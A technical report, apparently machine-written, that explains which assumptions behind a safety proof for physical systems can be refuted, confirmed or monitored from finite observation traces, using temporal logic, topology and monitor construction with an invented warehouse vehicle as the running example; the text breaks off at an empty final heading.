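# Which assumptions behind a safety proof can be refuted by watching the system run

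## Safety proofs, their assumptions and what a monitor observes

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine never does some stated bad thing, for example that a robot never hits a wall or a tank never overflows. The proof uses a world model, which is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. It shows that if the world model is right, and a list of assumptions about the machine and its environment holds, then the bad event never happens. That conclusion is the safety claim. A computer can check every step of the proof, but checking the assumptions requires observation, because they are about physical things such as brakes, radio links and warehouse floors. Engineers therefore watch the machine at work and compare its behaviour with what they assumed. They can watch only for a finite time, and it is far from obvious which assumptions they can refute by doing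 so.

### What a safety proof establishes

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a safety proof. It assumes that the robot's brakes guarantee a minimum deceleration b and that the robot takes at most a time ε to react. At speed v, the robot needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, plus room for the distance it covers and any speed it gains before reacting. The controller may therefore accelerate along a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than this total. If the robot starts at rest and the obstacles are stationary, it keeps clear of them in every possible run of the model. The paper proves this for all values of b and ε using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

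Changing an assumption also changes the claim that can be proved. When obstacles may move at up to a known speed, Mitsch and colleagues prove only that if a collision happens, the robot was standing still at the time. They also say that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", but that a proof cannot show that the model is realistic.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the logic into one formula. Let m be the model, x the data and other materials that went into the design, w the real machine and e the environment in which it runs. Let Ĝ be the guarantee about the model, G the corresponding guarantee about the real machine, and A the assumptions. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the formula reads:

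(m, x) ⊨ Ĝ and (w, e, m, x) ⊨ A together imply (w, e) ⊨ G.

Only A connects the model to the machine. Without A, the theorem about the model is still true, but we can't conclude anything about the machine from it.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published from 2014 to 2024. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although perception errors are an obvious cause of vehicle crashes. They also rewrote the assumptions in formal terms. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about when events happen, supplied just 3.0% of the language elements they used.

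That low figure may partly reflect how researchers phrase their assumptions. "The link is reliable" looks like a timeless statement, but it could mean that the link never drops, that it comes back after every drop, or that it eventually stays up for good. A finite log provides different evidence about each of these. The survey excluded unfalsifiable assumptions, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", but a finite log may not be enough to refute an assumption that is falsifiable in principle.

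### Why the assumptions need watching

Engineers can try the brakes on a test track before the machine goes into service. The environment is harder to check in advance because there is no definite environment until deployment, as Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. They start from a contract of the form A ⇒ G, which means that if the environment satisfies A, the component delivers G. Verification can establish this contract at design time. A program that monitors A in operation then adds a clause, ¬A ⇒ Alarm. This clause is hard to satisfy because an alarm must follow every failure of A, and the program can raise one based only on what it has read so far.

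A can fail in many ways. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, list faults, uncertain sensor values, actuator disturbances, physics simplified to make the proof tractable, and overconfident assumptions about other agents. They note that the proof applies to the real system only if that system fits the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that verifying machines with learned components also depends on models and assumptions from design time, while the machines then work in environments that nobody can fully anticipate.

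### Traces, properties and monitors

A trace is an infinite sequence of observations of a system and its surroundings, one for each time step. Traces are defined as infinite even though real machines eventually stop, because nobody knows beforehand when the last step will come. A run that does end can be extended by repeating its final state forever. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this convention. A finite beginning of a trace is called a prefix. At ten observations a second, an observer has only a prefix of 288,000 observations at the end of an eight-hour shift.

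A property is the set of traces that behave as described. For example, "the vehicle never exceeds 2 m/s" is the set of all traces in which no observation shows a higher speed. An assumption about observable behaviour is a property in this sense, and it holds exactly when the actual trace belongs to the set.

A monitor is a program that reads the trace step by step and gives a verdict of "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided" after each step. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, labels these verdicts true, false and "?".

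- The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the prefix satisfies the property. The prefix is then a bad prefix.
- The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation satisfies the property, which makes the prefix a good prefix.
- In all other cases the verdict is "undecided".

Suppose a property requires that a vehicle stay in its aisle until a gate opens, and that the gate does open. After three steps in the aisle with the gate shut, the verdict is "undecided". If the gate opens at the fourth step, the verdict becomes "satisfied". If the vehicle instead leaves the aisle with the gate still shut, it becomes "violated". Bollig proves that "satisfied" and "violated" are permanent. Later events cannot change them because any continuation of a longer run is also a continuation of the shorter run it extends.

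A property counts as violated only when no possible future could satisfy it. In the classical setting the monitor also has no model of the system, so every sequence of observations counts as a possible future, even if it is physically implausible.

The verdict depends just as much on what the trace records. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a small program that computes the length of a journey from satellite positions, one position to a line. The monitor checks that the latitudes the program reads are between −90 and 90 and that the times never run backwards. If the positions arrive without line breaks, one version of the program treats the entire stream as a single line, reads the first position and ignores the rest. The computed distance is then wrong, but the monitor raises no alarm because every number it received passed its checks.

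### Always, eventually and until

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic to the study of programs in 1977. Three of its symbols are enough to express the patterns that matter here.

The formula G p, read "always p", holds on a trace if p is true at every step. A vehicle whose speed in metres per second is 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 and then 1.4 forever satisfies G (speed ≤ 2). A speed of 2.1 at any step would violate it.

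The formula F p, read "eventually p", holds if p is true in at least one step. If ack means that an acknowledgement arrives, the trace *nothing, nothing, ack, nothing, nothing, …* satisfies F ack, whatever happens after the third step.

p U q, "p until q", holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. The trace *in aisle, in aisle, in aisle, gate open, …* satisfies in-aisle U gate-open. A vehicle that waits in its aisle forever in front of a closed gate does not, because q has to come. Everyday English is looser on this point ("wait here until I call" allows for no call), and the difference is easy to miss when an engineer turns a sentence into a formula.

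The operators can be combined, and their order matters. GF p means that at every step, p is true then or at some later step, so p is true infinitely often. FG p means that from some step on, p is always true. The trace *fresh, stale, fresh, stale, …*, which alternates forever, satisfies GF fresh but not FG fresh. The trace *down, up, down, up, up, up, …*, in which the link stays up from the fourth step on, satisfies both FG link-up and GF link-up.

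### Where the theory came from

The study of these patterns began with proofs about programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) used two kinds of statement about programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. One safety property is that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer. The proof of this property holds even for runs in which one process gets every turn and the other gets none. Only liveness proofs have to exclude such runs. Lamport took both terms from Petri nets, an older formalism for concurrent processes, where they have different meanings.

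Alpern and Schneider defined safety and liveness precisely in 1985. If a trace violates a safety property, the "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and no continuation can make up for it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning, because the "good thing" may still come. They separated the two because each calls for its own proof technique, but the definitions also determine what an observer could find out. Someone who has watched a finite part of a run could find that it has violated a safety property, but not that it has violated a liveness property.

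In a 2006 paper on PSL, a language for specifying hardware, Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks considered whether a monitor can still reach a definite verdict after observing a given prefix of a run. Continued monitoring is worthwhile if some finite continuation would lead to such a verdict, and a property is monitorable if such a continuation exists after every prefix. Bollig credits Pnueli and Zaks with this notion of monitorability. Everything below depends on sorting the safety proof's assumptions into classes by this kind of test.

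### A warehouse vehicle and its six assumptions

The running example is an invented vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse. It travels at 2 m/s, so it covers 20 cm in each time step of 0.1 s. The safety claim is that it never touches an obstacle.

Part of the proof is arithmetic. If each step of full braking removes at least 0.3 m/s, the vehicle stops within seven steps. It travels at most 0.77 m in that time, even if it loses speed only at the end of each step. One step of delay before the brakes come on adds 0.20 m, so 0.97 m of clear floor is enough. If the brakes have worn and remove only 0.2 m/s per step, stopping can take ten steps and 1.10 m, or 1.30 m with the delay. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the worn vehicle because its assumption about braking is false there.

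The braking figure is one of six assumptions on the proof's list.

| Assumption | Content | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Each full-brake step removes at least 0.3 m/s until the vehicle stands | G (full brake → speed falls by at least 0.3 m/s, or to zero) |
| Fresh readings | The distance sensor delivers a fresh reading again and again, forever | GF fresh |
| Link | From some moment on, the radio link stays up | FG link-up |
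| Acknowledgement | An acknowledgement arrives eventually | F ack |
| Load | The load, which no sensor measures, never exceeds 50 kg | G (load ≤ 50 kg) |
| Message loss | Whatever has happened so far, the network loses the next message with probability at most 0.1 | None in G, F and U: it is a bound on probabilities |

The message-loss assumption is a simple example of what Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) call a robust model in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. Such a model gives a set of permitted probabilities for the next observation after each history. The true probability may change from step to step and depend on the entire history, as long as it stays within the set. For example, a network that loses no messages all morning and one in ten all afternoon satisfies the assumption. The model uses a set because a single exact probability estimated from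 finite data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so monitoring the system to test it would reveal little.

The question for each of the six assumptions is whether any finite record could show it to be false. For braking, the record holds brake commands and speeds. Could some log of these refute the assumption? The second assumption is that fresh readings keep coming. If the sensor has repeated the same stale value for an hour, is the assumption refuted, or is an hour just a long gap? Another assumption is that the radio link will stay up from some moment on. If the link has dropped forty times this morning, do those drops count against the assumption at all?

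If an acknowledgement has not arrived after ten minutes, or after ten days, does the assumption that it will "eventually" arrive ever become false? The load assumption has the same form as the braking assumption, an "always" followed by a limit, but the load appears only in the proof's model, not in the trace. Could a trace that contains no weights show that a weight was too high? And if the network has lost nine of the last ten messages, is the bound of 0.1 wrong, or did the vehicle have bad luck during that second?

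## Which assumptions a finite trace can refute

Suppose the vehicle's log shows a full-brake command at 2.0 m/s and a speed of 1.8 m/s one step later. The speed fell by 0.2 m/s, but the braking assumption requires a fall of at least 0.3 m/s. The assumption is therefore false, and nothing the vehicle does afterwards can make it true.

Now suppose the log shows an hour of stale distance readings, which is 36,000 steps without a fresh one. The assumption GF fresh could still be true. If fresh readings resumed at the next step and kept arriving forever, the complete trace would satisfy the formula. Even a year of stale readings wouldn't refute it. An engineer who stops the vehicle after an hour is acting sensibly, but is relying on a different assumption, that fresh readings arrive within some limited time. The two cases differ in the form of the assumption, and the theory of monitoring classifies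 assumptions by that form.

### Bad prefixes, good prefixes and the classes they define

A prefix is bad if no continuation of it satisfies the property, and good if every continuation does. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) credits both terms to Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi.

An assumption is refutable if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. This is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

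A prefix is bad if none of its continuations satisfies the assumption. If an assumption has no bad prefix, every prefix has a continuation that satisfies it, so no finite trace can refute it. This is the definition of a liveness property.

Many assumptions are neither safety nor liveness properties. An example is "the vehicle never leaves its aisle, and it eventually reaches the dock". If the vehicle leaves the aisle, the log up to that step is a bad prefix. If it parks in the aisle forever, it also violates the assumption, but no prefix of that trace is bad because the vehicle could still drive to the dock. Such an assumption is partly refutable, because only some of its violations have a bad prefix.

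An assumption is confirmable if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. Confirmable assumptions are also known as co-safety or guarantee properties. A good prefix for an assumption is a bad prefix for its negation, so an assumption is confirmable exactly when its negation is refutable.

In *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, Peled and Havelund combine the two scales. They class a property as always, sometimes or never finitely refutable, and as always, sometimes or never finitely satisfiable. Here, "refutable" means always finitely refutable, and "confirmable" means always finitely satisfiable. The grid below has an example for each combination. A p or q without an operator means that it is true at the first step.

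| | Always satisfiable | Sometimes satisfiable | Never satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always refutable** | p | p or G q | G p |
| **Sometimes refutable** | p and F q | (p or GF p) and q | G q and F p |
| **Never refutable** | F p | G p or F q | GF p |

The two scales differ on the formula "G p or F q". No prefix refutes it, since q may still occur. One occurrence of q confirms it, but a trace on which p always holds and q never occurs satisfies the formula even though no prefix confirms it.

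The top left cell is smaller than it looks. If each observation can take only finitely many values, a property in that cell must have a deadline. To see this, draw all the undecided prefixes as a tree in which each prefix branches into its undecided one-step continuations. Each branching is finite, so if the tree were infinite it would contain an infinite path, and that path would be a trace that never gets a verdict. But every trace of such a property gets one. The tree is therefore finite, and some number of steps settles every trace. (The property that every trace satisfies is an odd case. It is both refutable and never refutable, because it has no violations at all, and it makes no difference to a proof.)

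### Monitorable properties and ugly prefixes

In terms of prefixes, a property is monitorable if every prefix has a finite continuation that is good or bad.

Every refutable assumption is monitorable. If some continuation of any given prefix violates the assumption, the violating trace has a bad prefix, and a monitor that follows the trace for long enough will reach it. If no continuation violates the assumption, the given prefix is already good. The same argument with "good" and "bad" exchanged shows that every confirmable assumption is monitorable.

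A property is not monitorable if it has an ugly prefix, which *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines as a prefix that no finite continuation can turn into a good or a bad one. After an ugly prefix, the monitor stays undecided whatever happens. By contrast, the monitor of "in aisle until the gate opens" is undecided while the vehicle waits but can still reach a verdict.

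The assumption "the vehicle passes its self-test at the first step, or fresh readings come again and again (GF fresh)" can be settled only at the first step. If the vehicle passes, the first observation is a good prefix. If it fails, the assumption depends on GF fresh, which no finite record can prove or refute. The failed test is therefore an ugly prefix, and further monitoring can't give a verdict. For GF fresh alone, even the empty prefix is ugly, so monitoring is pointless from the start. Peled and Havelund give algorithms that check, before and during a run, which verdicts remain possible.

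Properties in the five cells of the grid's top row and left column have no ugly prefixes, so they are all monitorable. For properties in the bottom right cell, every prefix is ugly. Each of the other three cells contains both monitorable and non-monitorable properties.

### Nearness between traces

*Topology, monitorable properties and runtime verification* (Diekert and Leucker, 2014) uses topology, the mathematics of nearness and limits, to characterise monitorable properties without reference to any particular logic. Topology also lets us describe all the classes at once.

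Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two different traces as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of observations the traces share before they first differ. Traces are therefore close if an observer needs a long time to tell them apart. For example, two traces that agree for three steps and then differ are 1/8 apart, while two that agree for an hour of the vehicle's operation are 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰ apart.

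After n steps, an observer knows that the actual trace continues the prefix seen so far. The possible continuations form a ball, a set of traces within distance 2⁻ⁿ of one another. Observing for longer shrinks the ball, but never to a single trace.

A set of traces is open if every trace in it has a ball around it that lies wholly inside the set. Such a ball consists of the continuations of a good prefix, so the open sets are the confirmable properties. A set is closed if its complement is open, which means that every trace outside the set has a ball around it that lies wholly outside. This ball consists of the continuations of a bad prefix, so the closed sets are the refutable properties.

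Closed sets also contain all their limits, which gives a quick test. Suppose the nth trace in a sequence has its only acknowledgement at step n. The sequence approaches the silent trace, in which no acknowledgement ever arrives. Every trace in the sequence satisfies F ack, but the silent trace does not, so F ack is not closed and therefore not refutable. The braking assumption is closed. If a sequence of traces with proper braking approaches a limit, every finite stretch of the limit also occurs in some trace of the sequence, so the limit contains no weak braking step either.

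A set is dense if every ball contains a member of the set, and the dense sets are the liveness properties. The rational numbers are likewise dense in the real numbers. No measurement, however precise, can rule out that a length is rational, because every interval contains a rational number.

The boundary of a property consists of the traces that have both satisfying and violating traces arbitrarily near them. These are exactly the traces on which a monitor never reaches a verdict. Diekert and Leucker showed that a property is monitorable if and only if its boundary is nowhere dense, which for a boundary means that it contains no ball. This is because a ball inside the boundary would be the set of continuations of an ugly prefix. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) lists this equivalence beside those for safety, co-safety and liveness.

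If the trace records only whether an acknowledgement arrives at each step, the boundary of F ack is a single point, the trace in which no acknowledgement ever arrives. A single point contains no ball, so F ack is monitorable. For GF fresh, every ball contains both satisfying and violating traces, so the boundary is the entire space and GF fresh is not monitorable.

Camerlo and Dagnino (2026), in *The complexity of being monitorable*, derive from Diekert and Leucker's results that every monitorable property is the union of an open set and a nowhere dense set. The open set contains the traces that some finite record confirms, and the nowhere dense set is a thin remainder. For the braking assumption the open set is empty, because no finite record confirms that braking will always work, so every trace of a vehicle with perfect brakes belongs to the remainder. "Thin" is defined here only in terms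 of balls and doesn't measure how likely a trace is or how much it matters. For example, the boundary of F ack contains a single trace, which is the failure that the assumption is supposed to exclude.

### A monitorable assumption can fail unnoticed

F ack, which says that an acknowledgement eventually arrives, is monitorable because an acknowledgement can confirm it at any time. Monitorability requires only that some definite verdict remain possible, and for F ack that verdict can only be "satisfied". A monitor of F ack therefore never raises an alarm. If no acknowledgement arrives, the verdict is "undecided" after ten minutes (6,000 steps) and still "undecided" after ten days (8.64 million steps).

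In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues describe a system that produces three kinds of event, called failure, success and recovery. The property is that failure never occurs and success eventually does. It is monitorable because a failure could follow any finite prefix and would prove a violation. But a system that produces recovery events forever also violates the property, because success never comes, and no finite prefix of that trace proves it. An engineer who tests the monitor by injecting a failure will see the alarm go off and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the monitor covers the whole property.

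Such a monitor covers a property's closure, which is the smallest safety property that contains it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues prove this again by another route. The closure can serve as the safety part. In the example, the closure is "failure never occurs", and "success eventually comes" can serve as the liveness part. A property and its closure have the same bad prefixes, so any alarm about the property is also an alarm about its closure. If an assumption is never refutable, its closure contains every trace, so no trace can raise an alarm.

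A property can be monitorable for an irrelevant reason. Diekert and colleagues take an arbitrary property of traces over two letters, a and b, and add a third letter, c, that the property does not allow. The property is now monitorable, even if it wasn't before, because a c could follow any prefix and would refute it. The monitor only waits for a c, and Diekert and colleagues call it useless. A similar property for the warehouse would be "fresh readings come again and again, and the sensor never sends fault code 99". This counts as monitorable even if the sensor has no fault code 99 and the monitor is waiting for an event that cannot happen.

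AOne proof usually relies on several assumptions, which together form a single property joined by "and". Amjad and colleagues prove that "not" and finite uses of "and" and "or" preserve monitorability. For "and", they extend a given prefix until it is good or bad for one property. If it is bad, it is also bad for the combination. If it is good, they extend it further until it is good or bad for the other property, which also settles the combination. Any finite combination of refutable and confirmable assumptions is therefore monitorable, including combinations that can fail unnoticed. If all the assumptions joined by "and" are refutable, the combination is refutable too, because any trace that violates it violates at least one assumption and so has a bad prefix.

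An infinite combination of monitorable properties can be unmonitorable. A finite trace can confirm each of the statements "at least one fresh reading arrives", "at least two arrive" and so on. Together they are equivalent to GF fresh (fresh readings arrive infinitely often), which is not monitorable. A thousand fresh readings confirm the first thousand statements but leave GF fresh undecided.

### What a monitor must guarantee

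Researchers disagree about which properties count as "monitorable". Aceto and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to definitions that don't specify what a monitor has to achieve. They order the definitions by the strength of the guarantee a monitor gives, and fewer properties qualify under stronger guarantees.

| Level | Guarantee | Properties that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | No verdict is wrong, but there may never be one | All |
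| Informative | Sound, with a verdict on at least one trace | Those with at least one good or bad prefix |
| Persistently informative | Sound, with a verdict still possible after every prefix | Those without ugly prefixes |
| Satisfaction-complete | Sound, with a "satisfied" verdict on every satisfying trace | Confirmable |
| Violation-complete | Sound, with a "violated" verdict on every violating trace | Refutable |
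| Complete | Both satisfaction-complete and violation-complete | Those both refutable and confirmable |

Aceto and colleagues count finite runs as traces too, which changes the last row. A run may then end before its first event, so a complete monitor would have to give the correct verdict before observing any event. This is possible only for the property that every trace satisfies and the property that no trace satisfies. If all traces are infinite, some useful properties also have complete monitors, such as "initialisation occurs within the first ten events".

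Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a given prefix, and later authors had to decide whether a monitorable property must pass the test after some prefix or after every prefix. The hierarchy also separates these two readings. "After some prefix" gives the informative level, and Aceto and colleagues consider this reading closer to the original intent. "After every prefix" gives the persistently informative level, and this report uses that reading because it is more common. The self-test example above is monitorable only on the weaker reading, "after some prefix".

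The weaker reading has a further drawback for a list of assumptions: Amjad and colleagues show that two assumptions can each satisfy it while their conjunction does not. For example, "the self-test passes, or fresh readings come infinitely often" and "the self-test fails, or fresh readings come infinitely often" each have a good prefix of length one. Their conjunction is equivalent to GF fresh, which has no good or bad prefix.

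In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier proposed a criterion that a property passes if no finite trace satisfying it receives the same verdict as a finite trace violating it. They claimed that with the verdicts "violated" and "undecided", exactly the safety properties pass. Aceto and colleagues found a counterexample in "success occurs again and again, forever". No finite trace satisfies this property, so there is no pair of traces to compare and the property passes automatically. It is not a safety property, though, because it has no bad prefix. The criterion would likewise classify GF fresh as a refutable assumption, although no finite trace can refute it.

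An assumption monitor has to be violation-complete. It is meant to satisfy the clause ¬A ⇒ Alarm from Sokolsky and colleagues, which requires an alarm whenever the assumption fails. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run would also satisfy this clause, so the monitor must be sound too, and the table's definition of violation-completeness includes soundness. Aceto and colleagues prove that a property has such a monitor exactly when it is a safety property. For an assumption monitor, the term to look for is therefore "refutable", because "monitorable" is too weak.

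Aceto and colleagues contrast a monitor that guards the input of a critical component, which must catch every violation, with a best-effort search for bugs, where catching some is still useful. A safety proof is closer to the first case, because its conclusion depends on every assumption on the list. When an assumption is only partly refutable, it is sensible to monitor its closure and record the rest as unchecked. Havelund and Peled (2023), in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*, report that practitioners commonly concentrate on safety properties, whose failures a monitor can always detect in finite time.

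The argument so far assumes infinite traces, but every real vehicle eventually stops. Aceto and colleagues note that if runs are finite and a monitor can see where they end, every property is monitorable, because the monitor can wait for the end before giving its verdict. For F ack, the monitor could report a missing acknowledgement only when the vehicle shuts down, which is too late if the acknowledgement was supposed to prevent a collision.

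### Four of the vehicle's assumptions

Four of the six assumptions can be classified from their formulas alone. FG link-up permits any finite number of drops, so the morning's forty dropped connections do not count against the link assumption, and a morning without drops would not count in its favour. This assumption and the fresh-readings assumption can be checked only in the limit. The load assumption needs other tools because the trace contains no weights, and the message-loss assumption needs them because a bound on probabilities is not a set of traces.

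Each proof in the table uses the fact that a monitor without a model of the system cannot rule out any sequence of observations as a continuation.

| Assumption | Refutable? | Confirmable? | Monitorable? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking: G (full brake → speed falls by at least 0.3 m/s, or to zero) | Yes | Never | Yes | Every violation contains a weak braking step, and the prefix ending there is bad; such a step could also follow any prefix without one. |
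| Fresh readings: GF fresh | Never | Never | No | After any prefix, fresh readings forever would satisfy it and stale readings forever would violate it. |
| Link: FG link-up | Never | Never | No | After any prefix, a link that stays up forever would satisfy it and one that stays down forever would violate it. |
| Acknowledgement: F ack | Never | Yes | Yes | After any prefix an acknowledgement could still arrive, and once it has arrived every continuation satisfies the formula. |

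## Computing an assumption's class and its monitor

An engineer can classify a short formula such as GF fresh by hand, working out what could still happen after a given prefix. This becomes error-prone for longer formulas, which a program handles better. The program builds a monitor for any assumption written with G, F and U, and the engineer can answer most questions about the assumption's class from the monitor's structure.

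### From a formula to a three-verdict machine

The construction starts from Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces one observation at a time. An automaton may have several possible moves for the same observation. Because an infinite trace has no last state to determine acceptance, the automaton accepts a trace if at least one possible sequence of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often.

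Bauer and colleagues build the monitor in six steps:

1. Write down the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each of them into a Büchi automaton.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which the automaton accepts at least one infinite trace. A state qualifies if a path leads from it to an accepting state that lies on a cycle.
4. Turn each automaton into a machine that reads prefixes and accepts a prefix if it can end in a marked state.
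5. Make both machines deterministic. Each state of the new machine is the set of states that the old one could be in.
6. Run the two machines side by side. The verdict is "violated" if the formula's machine rejects the prefix, "satisfied" if the negation's machine rejects it, and "undecided" if both accept. Then merge states that behave alike.

After step 4, the formula's machine accepts exactly the prefixes that have a satisfying continuation, so any prefix it rejects is bad by definition. The monitor therefore reports a violation at the earliest step where the observations alone can prove one. No deterministic machine with fewer states gives the same verdicts.

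### Two worked examples

Suppose the proof also assumes that after an emergency stop, nobody restarts the vehicle before an inspection. The trace begins at the stop, and the formula is ¬restart U inspection. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same form, in which a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising.

The Büchi automaton for the formula has two states, "waiting" and "inspected", and only "inspected" is accepting. The automaton stays in "waiting" while neither event occurs. An inspection moves it to "inspected", where it stays whatever follows. If a restart occurs in "waiting" without an inspection, the automaton has no available transition.

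The automaton for the negation also starts in "waiting" and stays there while neither event occurs. From "waiting", a restart without an inspection takes it to "restarted", where it remains, while an inspection leaves it with no move. Both states are accepting because a trace with neither event also violates the formula, since U requires the inspection to occur.

All four states have an accepted continuation, so step 3 marks them all. No observation allows more than one move, so step 5 only has to add a state "none" for a machine that has run out of moves. When run side by side, the machines can reach three combinations of states.

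| Observations so far | Formula's machine | Negation's machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | waiting | waiting | undecided |
| A restart before any inspection | none | restarted | violated |
| An inspection with no earlier restart | inspected | none | satisfied |

The automaton for GF fresh has two states, "last stale", where it starts, and "last fresh", which is accepting. The formula's negation is equivalent to "from some moment on, every reading is stale". The negation's automaton starts in "open" and can stay there on any reading. On a stale reading it can also move to "stale for good", its only accepting state, where it has no move on a fresh reading. Step 5 keeps track of both moves that a stale reading allows from "open".

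| Observations so far | Formula's machine | Negation's machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | last stale | open | undecided |
| Latest reading fresh | last fresh | open | undecided |
| Latest reading stale | last stale | open or stale for good | undecided |

Neither machine ever runs out of moves. Since all three combinations have the same verdict and lead only to one another, step 6 merges them into a single undecided state that loops on every observation.

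### Reading the class off the monitor

An assumption can be refuted only if some path leads from the monitor's starting state to "violated", and a finite record can confirm it only if some path leads to "satisfied". The monitor for GF fresh has a single state with no path to either verdict, so no finite record can refute or confirm that assumption.

An assumption is not monitorable if its monitor can reach an undecided state from which no path leads to either verdict. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls such a state a "?-trap". The monitor for "the self-test passes, or fresh readings come infinitely often" enters one when the test fails. Once the monitor exists, finding such traps takes polynomial time.

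For a monitorable assumption, some fixed sequence of observations always produces a verdict, whatever was observed before it. Diekert and colleagues prove that for a monitor with n states, this sequence need not be longer than (n − 1)² observations. For the restart formula, a single inspection is enough.

Two assumptions can have the same monitor even though only one of them is refutable. Suppose the proof only needs to exclude an early restart and doesn't require the inspection to happen. The formula is then "(¬restart U inspection) or G ¬restart". In the Büchi automata, "waiting" becomes accepting for the formula and stops being accepting for the negation. Step 3 still marks the same four states, so the monitor is identical to the one for the stricter formula. Only the looser assumption is refutable, because a vehicle that stands still forever without an inspection violates the stricter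 one without ever triggering an alarm.

A separate test checks whether the assumption equals its closure, the set of all traces on which the monitor never reaches "violated". The assumption is refutable exactly when the two are equal. Every satisfying trace belongs to the closure, so the test only has to look for a violating trace that does too. It deletes the monitor's "violated" state, runs the rest in parallel with the Büchi automaton for the negation, and checks whether the combination accepts any trace. Any trace it accepts violates the assumption without ever raising an alarm. If it accepts none, the assumption is refutable.

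For the stricter restart formula, the combination accepts the trace with neither event. For the looser formula, it accepts nothing, because the negation's automaton accepts only traces with an early restart, and an early restart sends the monitor to the deleted state. For GF fresh, it accepts the trace in which every reading is stale. Applying the same test to an assumption's negation shows whether the assumption is confirmable.

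### Why the operators don't settle the question

A formula's class can't always be read from its operators without building automata. Neither GF fresh nor GF stale is monitorable, but if each reading is either fresh or stale, "GF fresh or GF stale" is true on every trace, so its monitor reports "satisfied" before the first observation. Detecting such cases in general requires checking whether a formula can be false at all, which is hard for long formulas.

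Bauer turns this into a general argument. Deciding monitorability is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A simple rule for monitorability that a program could check in polynomial time would therefore make all those problems solvable in polynomial time, which hardly any computer scientist expects.

The wording of a formula can also cause a tool to miss a violation. "G (speed ≤ 2 or F false)" is equivalent to "G (speed ≤ 2)", because "false" never becomes true. Bauer and colleagues point out that some monitoring algorithms look for what Kupferman and Vardi call an informative prefix, one that shows from the parts of the formula as written why it fails. The longer formula has no such prefix, so these algorithms report nothing while the vehicle drives at 3 m/s. The six-step construction catches the violation because it checks which continuations remain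 possible, regardless of how the engineer wrote the formula.

Syntax can still help someone writing a new assumption. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) defines restricted sets of formulas for a logic with real-time constraints. In the paper, a formula is monitorable if some sound monitor detects all its violations or all its satisfactions. Every formula in the restricted sets is monitorable, and every monitorable formula is equivalent to one in the sets. A formula outside the sets may still be monitorable, so the sets are more useful for writing assumptions than for testing existing ones.

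### How hard the checks are

Diekert and colleagues give the complexity of the three main checks, which depends on how the engineer states the assumption. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and in EXPSPACE if the memory may grow exponentially. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class. The right-hand column covers assumptions written in temporal logic with only future operators, such as G, F and U.

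| Question | Büchi automaton as input | Temporal formula as input |
|---|---|---|
| Is it refutable? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it never refutable? | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is it monitorable? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE |

Someone with a safety proof needs to know whether every violation of an assumption produces an alarm. When the assumption is written as a formula, this is easier to decide than whether no violation produces one.

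The table's lower and upper bounds for monitorable formulas are far apart. Bauer had announced a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete for formulas too, but Diekert and colleagues treat the question as open, and Bollig still gives the same two bounds in 2026. Diekert and colleagues also report that the problem in the middle row was wrongly believed to need only polynomial memory for formulas.

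Some of these questions have no algorithm when the assumption involves clocks and real-time deadlines. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) studies properties given by timed Büchi automata, which can measure the time between events. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether a verdict is possible within a bounded number of steps. An algorithm can decide whether a "violated" verdict is possible within such a bound. The question is also decidable for either verdict if the engineer supplies a second automaton for the property's negation.

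Building the monitor can take a lot of time and memory even without clocks. Step 2 can make the automata exponentially larger than the formula, and step 5 can add another exponential. For some formulas, no deterministic monitor avoids this doubly exponential growth. Bauer and colleagues reduce the time and memory needed by skipping step 5. Their program instead stores the set of states that each automaton could currently be in and updates it after every observation.

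### How often practical specifications fail

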